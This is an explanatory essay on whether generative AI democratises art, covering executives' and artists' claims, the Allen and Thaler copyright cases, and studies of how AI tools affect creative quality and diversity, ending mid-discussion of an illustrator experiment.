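# Does generative AI democratise art, or only make content cheaper to produce?

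## What is claimed for generative AI in art, and how the claim can be tested

Generative AI is software, trained on existing works, that produces new text, images, music or video from a typed or spoken instruction, called a prompt. The companies that sell these tools, and some artists who use them, say that the tools democratise art. They argue that many people have ideas but lack craft, the trained skill needed to carry out an idea in a medium such as drawing, music or writing. Critics reply that the tools only make content cheaper to produce, and that a shortage of content never kept anyone out of the arts.

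Music generators show clearly what the software does for a person without craft. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman, who runs the Massachusetts song generator Suno, explained what happens when someone asks for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models write lyrics from the words "road trip", and the system expands "hip-hop" into a fuller set of style cues. Suno's audio model then uses the lyrics and cues to generate the sound as a continuous wave. Suno gave the model no list of notes or instruments, on the theory that musical knowledge would limit what it could produce. Shulman said the first attempt will probably miss what the user had in mind, because one line carries so little information, and the user can then try again. In WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), Shulman looks on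 as a colleague types "Afrobeat, flute, drums" and a tempo, gets a rhythm track back and adjusts it with editing tools, without either of them playing an instrument.

A song made from one typed line is fully AI-generated, because the person only writes prompts and selects from the results. When a singer records her own voice over a generated backing track, the song is AI-assisted, because a person does a substantial part of the execution. People who argue about "AI art" often mean different ends of this range.

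### Who makes the claim

Executives most often make the claim that generative AI democratises art, and they state it broadly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Axios (2026) that he used to laugh at people who had ideas but no technical skill, because they reminded him of someone with a great idea for a song who says "I just need that guy with the guitar". Now, he says, the "idea guys" are having their revenge. He described a computer game that probably amuses only people who work at OpenAI, and argued that a game for a few thousand players never used to be worth making and now is. Axios, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was more doubtful, saying that in its experience AI has made a real difference only for the very small share of people who generate ideas and are in a position to act on them.

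Altman had pitched video in similar terms. In *Sora 2*, the launch post for OpenAI's video app, he praised "making it really easy and fast to go from idea to result" and called people "natural-born creators". He also warned that such an app could decay into a "slop feed", slop being the common dismissive word for cheap AI-made content produced in bulk. In April 2025, when ChatGPT users were making images in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, he defended the trend on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Varun Mayya. He argued that lower barriers to entry let more people contribute to society, according to Kumar (2025), *'Big net win for society' says Sam Altman*.

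Shulman goes as far as Altman, saying that AI "lets everybody be creative in almost any domain". David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, has made more modest claims. According to the digital art site 80 Level, he told an interviewer that most of his users are ordinary people, that most of the images have no professional use, and that the tool is about imagination more than art.

Some artists make the claim too, often with a particular person in mind. Claire Silver, who has worked with AI since 2017, writes on her website that "the barrier of skill is swept away" and that taste takes its place. In a 2022 interview with Cohen, *CohentheWriter Interviews the AI Art Virtuoso*, she recalled a security guard at one of her exhibitions who loved the art and said he could not draw a stick figure. She opened the image generator DALL-E and had him type something. He got a picture of a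 man in Times Square at night, with lights reflecting in the water, and couldn't wait to show his wife. David Triguero, who is building a science-fiction world out of podcasts, pictures, stories and video, told Dean (2026), in *The AI world-building experiment that's becoming a unique sci-fi franchise*, that without AI the project "would still be a folder of notes".

Voices like these are a minority in the public discussion. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) is a close reading of 188 press articles and 19 company product descriptions found through Google and Bing searches. Most of the views in that material come from journalists and technology companies, and the artists who do appear mostly give a different account. The company descriptions present the loss of skill as a gain in access, as when the music generator Boomy offers original songs "in seconds, even if you've never made music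 before". Because the sample came from search rankings, it is a poor guide to what artists think in general, though it fairly reflects what a curious reader will find.

### The premises

Taken apart, the claim runs like this:

1. Craft keeps people who have ideas from making art.
2. Generative AI removes that barrier.
3. What comes out is the person's own work.
4. Other people will want it.
5. So more people take part in art.

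Both sides agree that generative AI tools lower a barrier to making art. In *Generative AI doesn't "democratize creativity"*, Leon Furze, an Australian author and educator, rejects the democratisation claim but grants that making a digital image with a text prompt is far easier than making one in Adobe Illustrator, which he says could take a lifetime to master.

Whether the user made the result is more contentious. In *Should AI Democratize Art?* (2025), the philosopher Kenneth Boyd argues that an image generator makes the picture for a person rather than helping the person make it. If he is right, the generator may produce an interesting picture without giving anyone a way into art. The short-story writer Ted Chiang, quoted at length in *Generative AI and Creative Work*, offers an argument that supports Boyd's. A short prompt for a ten-thousand-word story leaves thousands of choices open,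 and the software fills them with an average of what other writers chose or an imitation of one writer. Chiang thinks the artistry lies in how the large and small choices affect each other, so a person who makes only the large ones has skipped most of the work.

Silver's practice is the best answer to this, but only a partial one. She generates thousands of images to keep a handful, feeds in her own drawings, and mixes models. By late 2022 she had saved about 300,000 images and issued just over 1,000. She makes a great many choices, but mostly between finished pictures, and Chiang's point concerns the choices made within a picture. The security guard, who typed one line, made far fewer choices of either sort. The two may therefore differ in whether they count as authors, in law or in art.

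### The rival reading

Critics argue that anyone could already pick up a pencil, learn an instrument or write a story, but newcomers lacked attention and pay. Cheaper production adds works without giving listeners more time or buyers more money. A newcomer can therefore make more work without being any likelier to find people who want it. Thornton writes in *Creativity Was Already Free*, "What was not democratic was distribution and compensation", and thinks AI makes both worse. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close general submissions because it received so many machine-written stories. When that happens, the editors who choose what appears matter more. A handful of companies also own the models and collect the profits, so the public can use the product but has no control over it.

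Furze also points out that anyone with the device, connection and subscription that generative AI requires can run ordinary creative software, some of which is free. The price of software was therefore not the obstacle, but the time needed to learn it may still have been, since Furze himself says how long that takes. Boyd, though critical of the democratisation claim, replies to the pencil objection that most people can make something, but without training they cannot make what they have in mind.

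Boyd then asks whether that is an injustice or merely a fact about skill, using basketball as a comparison. Building courts in a neighbourhood that has none removes a barrier residents did not choose. Handing out prosthetics that let anybody jump like a professional makes up for a lack of ability, and Boyd sees little reason to want that. He compares most users of AI art tools to the people given prosthetics.

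Some people lost the use of a craft through no choice of their own. AVIXA's *How AI is Empowering Creatives with Chronic Illness* describes Amli Murphy, whose illness left her unable to perform on stage or paint at an easel, and who now works with generative AI. Silver meant to be a writer until an illness damaged her recall of words. By Boyd's own test, these cases belong with the missing basketball courts. They weaken the claim that anyone could pick up a pencil, though it remains roughly true of healthy adults with a free evening, who lack only the years of practice.

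The rival reading also has a weakness, because it assumes that new works compete for a fixed amount of attention. Altman's game for a few thousand players is a counterexample if those players had nothing comparable before, but it supports the critics if they stopped playing something else. Which of these happens when it becomes cheaper to enter the market is an economic question, and the answer may differ between books, songs and pictures.

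Earlier technologies that made art easier or cheaper to produce give some support to both sides. Photography let people make a likeness without learning to draw, and Silver makes this comparison when she calls AI "a camera for your imagination" in Avant Arte's *Claire Silver*. Self-publishing let writers put out books that no publisher had accepted. Shulman recalls that home recording let thirteen-year-olds make beats in their bedrooms, and that people feared a flood of bad music. He grants that the bad music came, but says that more great music and new kinds of stars came too. But the photographer still had to stand somewhere and frame the shot, and the bedroom producer still had to put the beat together. Generative software can do that part as well, so the precedents cannot settle whose work the result is.

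### Three senses of democratisation

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "democratise" in three senses. *Access to making* means being able to produce a work one could not have produced before. *Access to an audience* means having a real chance that other people will find and choose the work. *Access to income and ownership* means being able to earn from the work and hold rights in it.

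Altman uses all three senses. In the Sora post he starts with how easy it is to make a video and, within a sentence or two, promises audiences better art and entertainment. By the Axios interview he is talking about what people will pay. Thornton's complaint is about the last sense, which he extends from rights in one's own song to control of the models.

A person can have one kind of access without the others. WBUR reports that after Udio, Suno's main rival, signed its licensing deal with Universal Music, its users could still generate songs but could no longer download them. Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, objects on behalf of artists whose recordings AI music companies used without consent or payment. One group's gain in access may depend on another group losing income or control.

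Work that people make for themselves doesn't need an audience. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before, and that they mean a lot to him though 99.999 percent of the planet has no interest in hearing them. He says that 90 percent of Suno's users create something on any given day, and that most don't intend to take it anywhere else. He compares this to cooking, which people enjoy even when a restaurant would feed them better. For songs like these, the claim doesn't have to assume that other people will want the work, and it holds if the parent and child are pleased. But it then shows only that more people have an enjoyable pastime, which doesn't support the larger promises about culture or livelihoods. Suno's users are also a poor sample for estimating how many other people would want to make songs, because they came to Suno to do that.

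### How audiences respond, and how anyone can tell

For work that does go out to strangers, three responses matter. Acceptance means people choose AI work as readily as human work. Discount means they value it less once they know its origin. Avoidance means they refuse it or filter it out. The difference between discount and avoidance matters in practice because a maker with almost no costs can respond to a discount by charging less, but a lower price won't win over a listener who has filtered out AI work.

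Researchers have three main ways to find out which response prevails. In a blind test, people judge works without being told who or what made them. This can show whether people like AI work on its own merits, but not how they respond once they learn its origin. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, studied a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of fifty pictures and were asked to name a favourite. They point out that people who get no label decide for themselves who made a work. Believing that a human made it might increase their enjoyment, or their enjoyment might persuade them that a human made it, and a survey of this kind cannot fully separate the two.

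A label experiment takes the opposite approach. Participants see works labelled, for example, "human-made" or "AI-made", often regardless of the truth. If the work stays the same and labels are assigned at random, any difference in the ratings comes from the label. This is strong evidence about bias, but it doesn't show whether human or AI work is better. Chen and colleagues note that art outside the laboratory rarely comes with a reliable label. They also distinguish people's opinion of AI art as a category from their response to a particular work, since someone who dislikes AI art can still love one AI picture.

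Market data (sales, streams, prices, commissions) record how people spent their money and time. They are the only direct evidence on income, but also the hardest evidence to interpret, because sellers may not disclose that they used AI, platforms decide what buyers see first, and a change in sales after a new tool arrives can have other causes.

Survey ratings are especially easy to read too much into, as an experiment in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) illustrates. In it, 654 people in the United States read the same short story, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in the manner of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. The story stopped midway, and each reader stated how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of transcription work they would do, to read the ending. A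 randomly drawn price then decided whether they got the ending and what they gave up for it, so their answers had real consequences.

Readers who saw the AI label rated the story as less authentic, less atmospheric and less deserving of publication. But they offered practically as much money and work to read the ending as other readers did. This held even for the third or so who said they would have paid more for a human writer. Ratings reflect how good readers think a story is, or feel it ought to be, while an offer of money reflects whether they want to know how it ends. The experiment doesn't test whether readers avoid AI fiction, because everyone in it had already read half the story, and a reader who refuses AI fiction would have stopped at the label.

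## A prize-winning picture made by prompting, and whether its maker is its author

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made by typing prompts into Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register his copyright, and he sued. His case has become the main American test of the third premise behind the democratisation claim, that a generator's output is the work of the person who prompts it.

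### How Allen made the picture

The fullest account of his method is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government lawyers argue against him in the brief, but they take their description of his method from what he told the Office. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, used the "variations" feature, which generates four more in a similar style and composition, and chose the final image from those. He enlarged it in Midjourney, fixed flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

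Allen never disclosed the prompts. He told the Office that they covered such things as the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, colours, composition and period style. Revealing them, he said, would be like explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Allen argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. That may well be true, but his secrecy weakens his case, because without the prompts nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got.

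Allen's application named him as sole author and didn't mention AI. The Copyright Office learned that he had used it because the prize had made national news. Its examiner accepted that Allen's edits added some authorship, and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. Allen declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, according to the law firm McBrayer's timeline, and he sued in September 2024.

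In August 2025 he asked the court to decide in his favour without a trial. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, his filing equated Midjourney with a camera. The government responded with its own motion on 16 January 2026. The case is before Judge William J. Martinez in the federal court in Colorado. The Artificial Inventor Project, which supports test cases on AI-made work, listed no ruling on its *Allen v Perlmutter* page at the end of August 2026.

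The dispute between Allen and the U.S. Copyright Office is narrower than headlines suggest. The Office objects only to his claiming the part of the picture that the software generated. It never called the picture unoriginal, and it has granted thousands of registrations for works whose makers used AI. The prize didn't help Allen's claim because the Office doesn't judge artistic merit.

### What the Copyright Office means by control

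The U.S. Copyright Office set out its reasoning in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. Copyright protects the expression of an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The author is the person who turns the idea into a fixed expression, such as a particular painting or sequence of words.

An author can delegate the physical work. A poet does not have to run the printing press, and in a 1991 case a man who had assembled maps and given a printer exact directions could count as the author of the printed result. But the court required the delegated work to be "rote or mechanical transcription". Control in this sense means that the person's decisions determine what the audience sees, down to how a figure stands and where the light falls.

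A prompt does not determine those things, largely because image generators rely on randomness. Midjourney starts from random visual noise, which its model turns into a picture that fits the words, so the same words with new noise give a different picture. The court record includes twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All are green owl-shaped pitchers, but their shapes, shades and eyes differ. Midjourney's guide warned users that the software would randomise anything they left out.

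Longer prompts narrow the range of possible pictures but do not fully determine the result. The US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long string of photographic terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe, but it lacked the detailed wood that the prompt specified and included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt had not requested.

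Allen's 624 attempts don't help him on this view. Effort doesn't count towards copyright under American law, and the Office compares resubmitting a prompt to rolling the dice again. Its lawyers add that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. But the comparison with dice is a little too strong. By the government's own description, Midjourney's variations feature carried the style and composition of an image Allen had chosen into the next batch, so at least one of his selections shaped what followed.

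Some scholars think the Office draws the line in the wrong place. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told it that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should be the author. The Office leaves room for that view by limiting its conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025. Its lawyers say that Allen's case doesn't concern newer models, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A prompter's claim to authorship is stronger when a model follows instructions more closely, but some systems rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, which the Office thinks weakens the claim.

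People who do more than prompt can own what they add. The Office describes several ways of doing so:

- **Supplying their own material.** The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn mask with roses into a generator and asked for a photorealistic version. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible in the output, but not the realistic lighting and texture.
- **Selecting and arranging.** Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined the artist's own text with Midjourney images. Copyright covers the text and the arrangement of images and words on the pages, while each image on its own is free to copy.
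- **Editing.** Midjourney lets a user mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part, for example to turn a meadow trail into a stream. The Office says such tools can give control over individual elements, and that whether the changes are creative enough depends on the case.
- **Using AI output inside a larger work.** A film with AI-generated backgrounds is still copyrightable as a film.

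### Thaler, and the law elsewhere

A separate case has settled the easier question of whether a machine can be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that he said his software, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own, with the software named as the author. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if the author is human, since copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and certain rights pass to widows and children. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

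The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's appeal doesn't endorse the ruling against him, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the human authorship requirement in another case. Thaler also credited the machine as the author, whereas Allen claims authorship himself, so the judges in Thaler's case didn't need to decide how much a human prompter must contribute.

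Courts elsewhere have been more willing to treat prompters as authors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion was its author, because his more than 150 prompts and later adjustments expressed his personal choices. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Japan's guidelines list the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as relevant factors, while the US Copyright Office gives neither any weight by itself. A person who works as Allen did might therefore hold the copyright in Beijing but not in the United States.

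### What the rules mean for a person with only an idea

In the United States, the security guard who typed one line for Claire Silver can print the picture he got, give it to his wife or sell it, but he can't stop anyone else from copying it. If his prompt were creative enough, he might own the copyright in its wording, but not in the picture.

The prompter's lack of exclusive rights hardly matters for a keepsake, but it matters a good deal to Sam Altman's "idea guys", because a publisher or client who wants exclusive use of an image is paying for a right they don't have. The remedy is to write, draw, edit or arrange something, which a person without craft is the least able to do well. So the law tends to deny ownership to the people the tools are supposed to help.

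The Office advised Congress against creating a new right for AI output. It argued that developers already have enough incentive to build the tools, and that a large volume of cheap work might crowd out human authors. It also rejected the argument that disabled people need such a right, because copyright already covers a disabled author who uses AI to carry out her own expression. But the test considers how a person uses the tool, not why, so an artist who can no longer hold a brush and works only by prompting gets the same answer as Allen.

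Registration also depends on applicants being honest. If Allen's picture had not become famous, the Office might have registered it without knowing he had used Midjourney. Applicants who hide their use of AI take a risk, since a court can cancel a registration if the applicant knowingly claimed someone else's material, but this is likely to come to light only in a dispute. People who use no AI also come under suspicion, and some illustrators now have to prove that they drew their own pictures.

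### Choices and commissions

Most people argue about whether Allen is the artist in the ordinary sense of the word. Copyright is a narrower question, and a court ruling for or against him would not settle that argument.

Ted Chiang's 2024 objection that a prompt contains few choices applies much less to Allen than to the security guard. But the number of choices matters less than how much of the finished work they determine, which is close to the Office's idea of control. A haiku has fewer words than many prompts, but the poet is clearly its author because the poet chose every word the reader sees, whereas the words of a prompt do not appear in the picture.

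Other critics compare prompting to commissioning. Universal Music Group told the U.S. Copyright Office that a prompter is like someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. Universal has money at stake, but judges reasoned this way long before AI. In 1990 an appeals court held that a home builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished plans was not an author of them. The Office thinks a prompter has even less control than a patron, who can watch a human artist work, understand the process and ask for something else.

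A patron isn't the author of a painting because the painter is. With Midjourney, however, there is no painter, and Allen could reasonably say that he is the only person available. The Office replies that a work can have no author, as when an appeals court denied copyright in a Chicago wildflower garden because living plants owe their form to nature. By contrast, when a computer-generated work has no human author, British law treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. Nobody has yet tested how that applies to generative AI. The commissioning argument is good evidence that the prompter didn't make the picture, but it doesn't settle who should own it.

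Allen's main reply is a comparison with photography, where a machine also makes the image. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde as a work of authorship because Sarony had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade. Photographers own only what their decisions put into the picture. In a later case, a photographer could not claim the pose of a father and daughter, their clothes or the church behind them.

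An ordinary snapshot is a harder case for the Office. Someone who takes a phone picture at a birthday party makes perhaps two decisions and normally gets copyright in the result, while Allen made hundreds. But pointing the phone determines what is in the picture. Allen's decisions about tone and period didn't determine the figures, their dresses or the background, and he didn't claim to have specified them. That distinction seems fair for Midjourney as it was in 2022, though it makes authorship depend on how closely a particular program follows instructions.

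Repeatedly selecting from a model's outputs supports a claim to authorship less than it first appears to. One group of publishers likened the persistent prompter to a painter who keeps dabbing until the canvas matches the picture in his head. The Authors Guild instead compared the prompter to a roulette player who spins until a good number comes up. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, imagines a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance and finds exactly that in a gallery. She has chosen well but hasn't painted anything. Allen concedes that picking one shell from a beach may not make a person its owner.

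His lawyers also cite a court's 1951 remark that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own, but in that example the engraver's own hand still made the mark. Selecting images gives a stronger claim to authorship when each choice shapes what comes next. Silver, who feeds her own drawings back into the models, has a better claim than someone who only accepts or rejects outputs. A creative arrangement of her chosen images could also be protected by copyright as a collection, even if the individual images were not.

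Comparing prompters to film directors, who often neither act nor operate the camera, makes a better case for the authorship of people using current tools than for Allen's. A director can ask an actor to say a line again more slowly and keep everything else the same, whereas Allen, according to the government, could only accept or reject a whole image. Region editing and plain-English revision come much closer to directing.

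Conceptual art seems to give the most support to an artist who supplies only the idea, because the idea is openly the work. Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings and had other people draw them, and in 1967 he described the idea as "a machine that makes the art". In the same essay he called the execution "a perfunctory affair", because the artist had made all the decisions beforehand. But when a prompt becomes a picture, the execution supplies most of what the viewer sees. Some of LeWitt's instructions did leave a lot of decisions to the people drawing, and those are the nearest precedent for prompting. An artist who presented the prompt itself as the work would be its author without much argument, but most people who use Midjourney want the picture.

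### What the tool replaced

The country singer Randy Travis lost much of his speech to a stroke. In 2024 he released "Where That Came From", a new song in his recognisable voice. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the song first. A model built for the project from Travis's earlier vocal tracks, under his supervision, then converted Dupré's recording into Travis's voice while keeping its phrasing, articulation and dynamics. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the recording because the AI was used as a tool and did not generate the expression.

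The software replaced only part of Travis's physical ability to sing. It supplied the sound of his voice, while Dupré supplied the skill of singing the line. Travis and the people he worked with judged the result, and they knew what a Randy Travis record should sound like. His case is strong evidence that AI can give an artist back something he had lost, but weak evidence that it can replace musical training. Few people with an idea for a song have a back catalogue to train a model on or a professional singer to record the guide vocal.

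Paul Freeman, a practised collage artist, built his own AI tools for a 2026 residency at Calgary's Central Library. He already had the skill that such tools are usually said to make unnecessary. Collage artists have always worked with material that other people made. Their art lies in choosing and arranging the pieces, which is the kind of contribution the Office protected in *Zarya of the Dawn*. If an AI tool supplies the scraps and the artist still decides where they go, the tool replaces some of the searching and cutting but leaves the judgement to him. Building the tools also involves deciding what kinds of scraps they produce.

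Allen's case is different from both. Midjourney replaced the skill of drawing and painting, as its makers intend, and most of the judgement a painter exercises within a picture, such as where each figure stands and what she wears. Allen still judged which picture was best, and the state fair's judges evidently agreed with his taste. How far the picture is his own depends on whether one thinks of the artist as the person who recognises a good image or the person who works out what goes into it.

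## Three studies of what the tools do for novices and for professionals

Allen won a state fair competition without painting the picture, but he is known only because he won, so his case can't show whether generative AI removes the craft barrier for people in general. Testing that requires comparing more and less skilled people, with and without the tools. Three studies come close to this. One offered AI story ideas to members of the public, another followed artists on a sharing site before and after they started using image generators, and the third recorded illustrators at work. All three tested tools from 2022 to 2024, which newer models have overtaken. Later work has confirmed some of their findings and qualified others.

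### Story ideas from GPT-4

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They didn't select for writing ability. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote unaided. The others could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, either once or up to five times, but couldn't paste it into their story or ask the model for anything else.

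Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some of the writers had received help. They rated novelty and "usefulness", which meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could become a publishable book. Writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty and 9 percent higher on usefulness than unaided writers, gains of between 0.3 and 0.5 of a point. A single idea helped less.

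The gains went mostly to the less inventive writers. Before writing, everyone took a quick test of inventiveness, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. People who did well on it wrote highly rated stories, and using AI didn't change their scores. Among people who did badly, access to five AI-generated ideas raised novelty by 10.7 percent, usefulness by 11.5 percent and ratings of how well written the story was by up to 26.6 percent, which brought them level with the most inventive writers.

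This seems encouraging for the democratisation claim but doesn't fit it well, because Sam Altman's "idea guys" have ideas and lack craft, whereas in this experiment the software supplied the idea and the person did the writing. The word test also measured inventiveness, not skill with prose. The result shows that AI can help people who are short of ideas. Doshi and Hauser themselves doubted that it would carry over to drawing, because most people have some practice at writing, but many have almost none at drawing and could make little use of an idea for a picture.

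The writers also seemed unaware of the benefit. Those with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than unaided writers rated theirs, and writers who thought poorly of their stories were no more likely to have asked for an idea.

### Better stories that are more alike

AI ideas also made the stories more similar. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Access to AI ideas raised this similarity by about a tenth of the range found among unaided stories. The effect is modest, but they compare it to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

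Later evidence suggests that the loss of variety is the larger effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. On creative tasks, people working with AI outscored people working alone by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. The variety of their ideas was 0.86 of a standard deviation lower.

Doshi and Hauser's writers could only press a button, whereas most chatbot users can go back and forth with the chatbot. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this freer kind of use with GPT-5 mini, a newer model. They had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant. Separately, they promised half of each group bonuses for originality and the other half for technical quality.

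Of the story writers who had AI, 91 percent asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many opened with some version of "I woke up in". People then rewrote them, and the finished texts were much more varied than the drafts, but they were still significantly more alike than unaided texts in 19 of 28 comparisons. Bonuses for originality made the pitches more varied. The stories also became more varied, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

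In the story task, participants who kept little of the AI's wording wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. How alike the stories are therefore depends largely on how much of the AI's text people keep. But to avoid sounding like everyone else, participants had to do more of the writing themselves, which takes the craft that the tools are supposed to make unnecessary.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the "idea guy" more directly. They passed stories along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them, using the older GPT-4 Turbo for the AI roles. Readers who didn't know which stories were which rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. But the human stories scored higher on a measure of variety, at 0.53 compared with 0.19 for the AI stories.

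Li and colleagues then put a person into one role and left the rest to AI. When a person planned the story, readers rated the result about as highly as an all-AI story, and the stories became more varied, even after the AI's later rewriting. A human reviser at the end also added variety, but ratings fell. So a person who brings only a plan can get a competent and more distinctive story out of the software. The participants were paid volunteers with a 20-minute limit, and an experienced novelist's plan might have done more.

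### Artists who took up image generators

Image generators turn an idea into a finished picture, so they bear more directly on the craft barrier. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied over 4 million works by more than 50,000 artists on a large art-sharing site. They identified about 5,800 artists who had started using tools such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, mainly from the artists' own picture tags. They compared changes in these artists' work after adoption with changes in other artists' work over the same months. This controls for differences between the groups that stay constant over time.

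People who adopted the tools posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and 15 extra in the next. The increase later settled at around 25 percent. Viewers also marked the pictures as favourites more often, in about 2 of every 100 views before adoption and 3 of every 100 by the sixth month.

Zhou and Lee measured novelty separately for what a picture shows and how it looks. On average, adopters' subjects became more alike, though their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. Their visual styles also became more alike, and even their most visually distinctive pictures became less distinctive.

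Favourites rose most for artists who found fresher subjects after adopting AI, however original they had been before. Artists whose visual style was already distinctive gained the most from fresh subjects, but they lost favour if they pushed that style further. Zhou and Lee conclude that having ideas and choosing well among outputs now matter more than manual skill. Claire Silver similarly argues that taste takes the place of skill. Zhou and Lee's finding is only a correlation, though, and nobody observed how these artists worked.

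Zhou and Lee also measured how unequally favourites were shared among artists, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. It was 0.794 among adopters, 0.807 among artists who never adopted and 0.824 among those who had not yet adopted but later did. They describe this as a potential step towards a more democratised field. It is a very small step, since favourites were highly concentrated in every group and the difference between adopters and artists who never adopted could plausibly be chance.

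People also chose whether to adopt the tools, so someone with a renewed enthusiasm for making pictures might both post more and try a new tool. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and their results held up, but the checks can't replace random assignment. Favourites aren't sales, so the study provides little evidence about income.

In their follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 artists up to December 2023. They mapped every picture by its subject, with similar subjects close together, and drew a boundary around the whole set. Pictures at the corners of the boundary counted as new ideas. AI users contributed about 2.2 percent more of these than comparable artists who didn't use AI. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of pictures each group made, AI users contributed about 2.1 percent fewer. The extra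 novelty came from making more pictures, each of which was slightly less likely to introduce a new subject.

The new ideas came from more people. Before the tools arrived, the most prolific tenth of the artists who later used AI produced nearly 35 percent of that group's new ideas. Their share rose after Midjourney appeared, then fell to about 23 percent by late 2023, after the release of a version of Stable Diffusion that anyone could download and modify. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30 percent throughout. This is better evidence of wider participation than the small difference in favourites. But most people on the site are hobbyists, and a picture with an unusual subject isn't necessarily good.

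### Illustrators who stopped sooner

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment with 219 illustrators in China. The researchers call them professionals, but the group included students, the average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Each illustrator made two pictures of scenes from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose 168 illustrators to make the first picture without AI and the second with the option of using Tiamat, a Chinese image generator similar to Midjourney. The other 51 made both pictures without AI. To encourage effort, the researchers offered everyone the chance to win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

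The illustrators recorded themselves working, and the researchers took a snapshot every 15 minutes. Expert judges scored the snapshots and finished pictures out of 100 without knowing who had used AI. With AI, the pictures reached an average of 53 points within 15 minutes, which had taken the same illustrators an hour without it. After that the AI-aided pictures improved slowly, and the others caught up. Among people who worked the full 150 minutes, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

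Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Without it, most illustrators worked until the time limit. With it, many stopped after about an hour, when further work was barely raising the score. 77 percent spent less time on the AI-aided picture than on their first. About 64 percent scored higher and 36 percent scored lower, and most of those who scored lower had also worked less. The average score rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

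An invented example shows why a sensible person might use a better tool and end up with a worse picture. Suppose an illustrator keeps working as long as the next half-hour will add at least five points.

| Minutes worked | Score without AI (invented) | Score with AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 55 |
| 60 | 42 | 61 |
| 90 | 52 | 64 |
| 120 | 60 | 66 |
| 150 | 66 | 67 |

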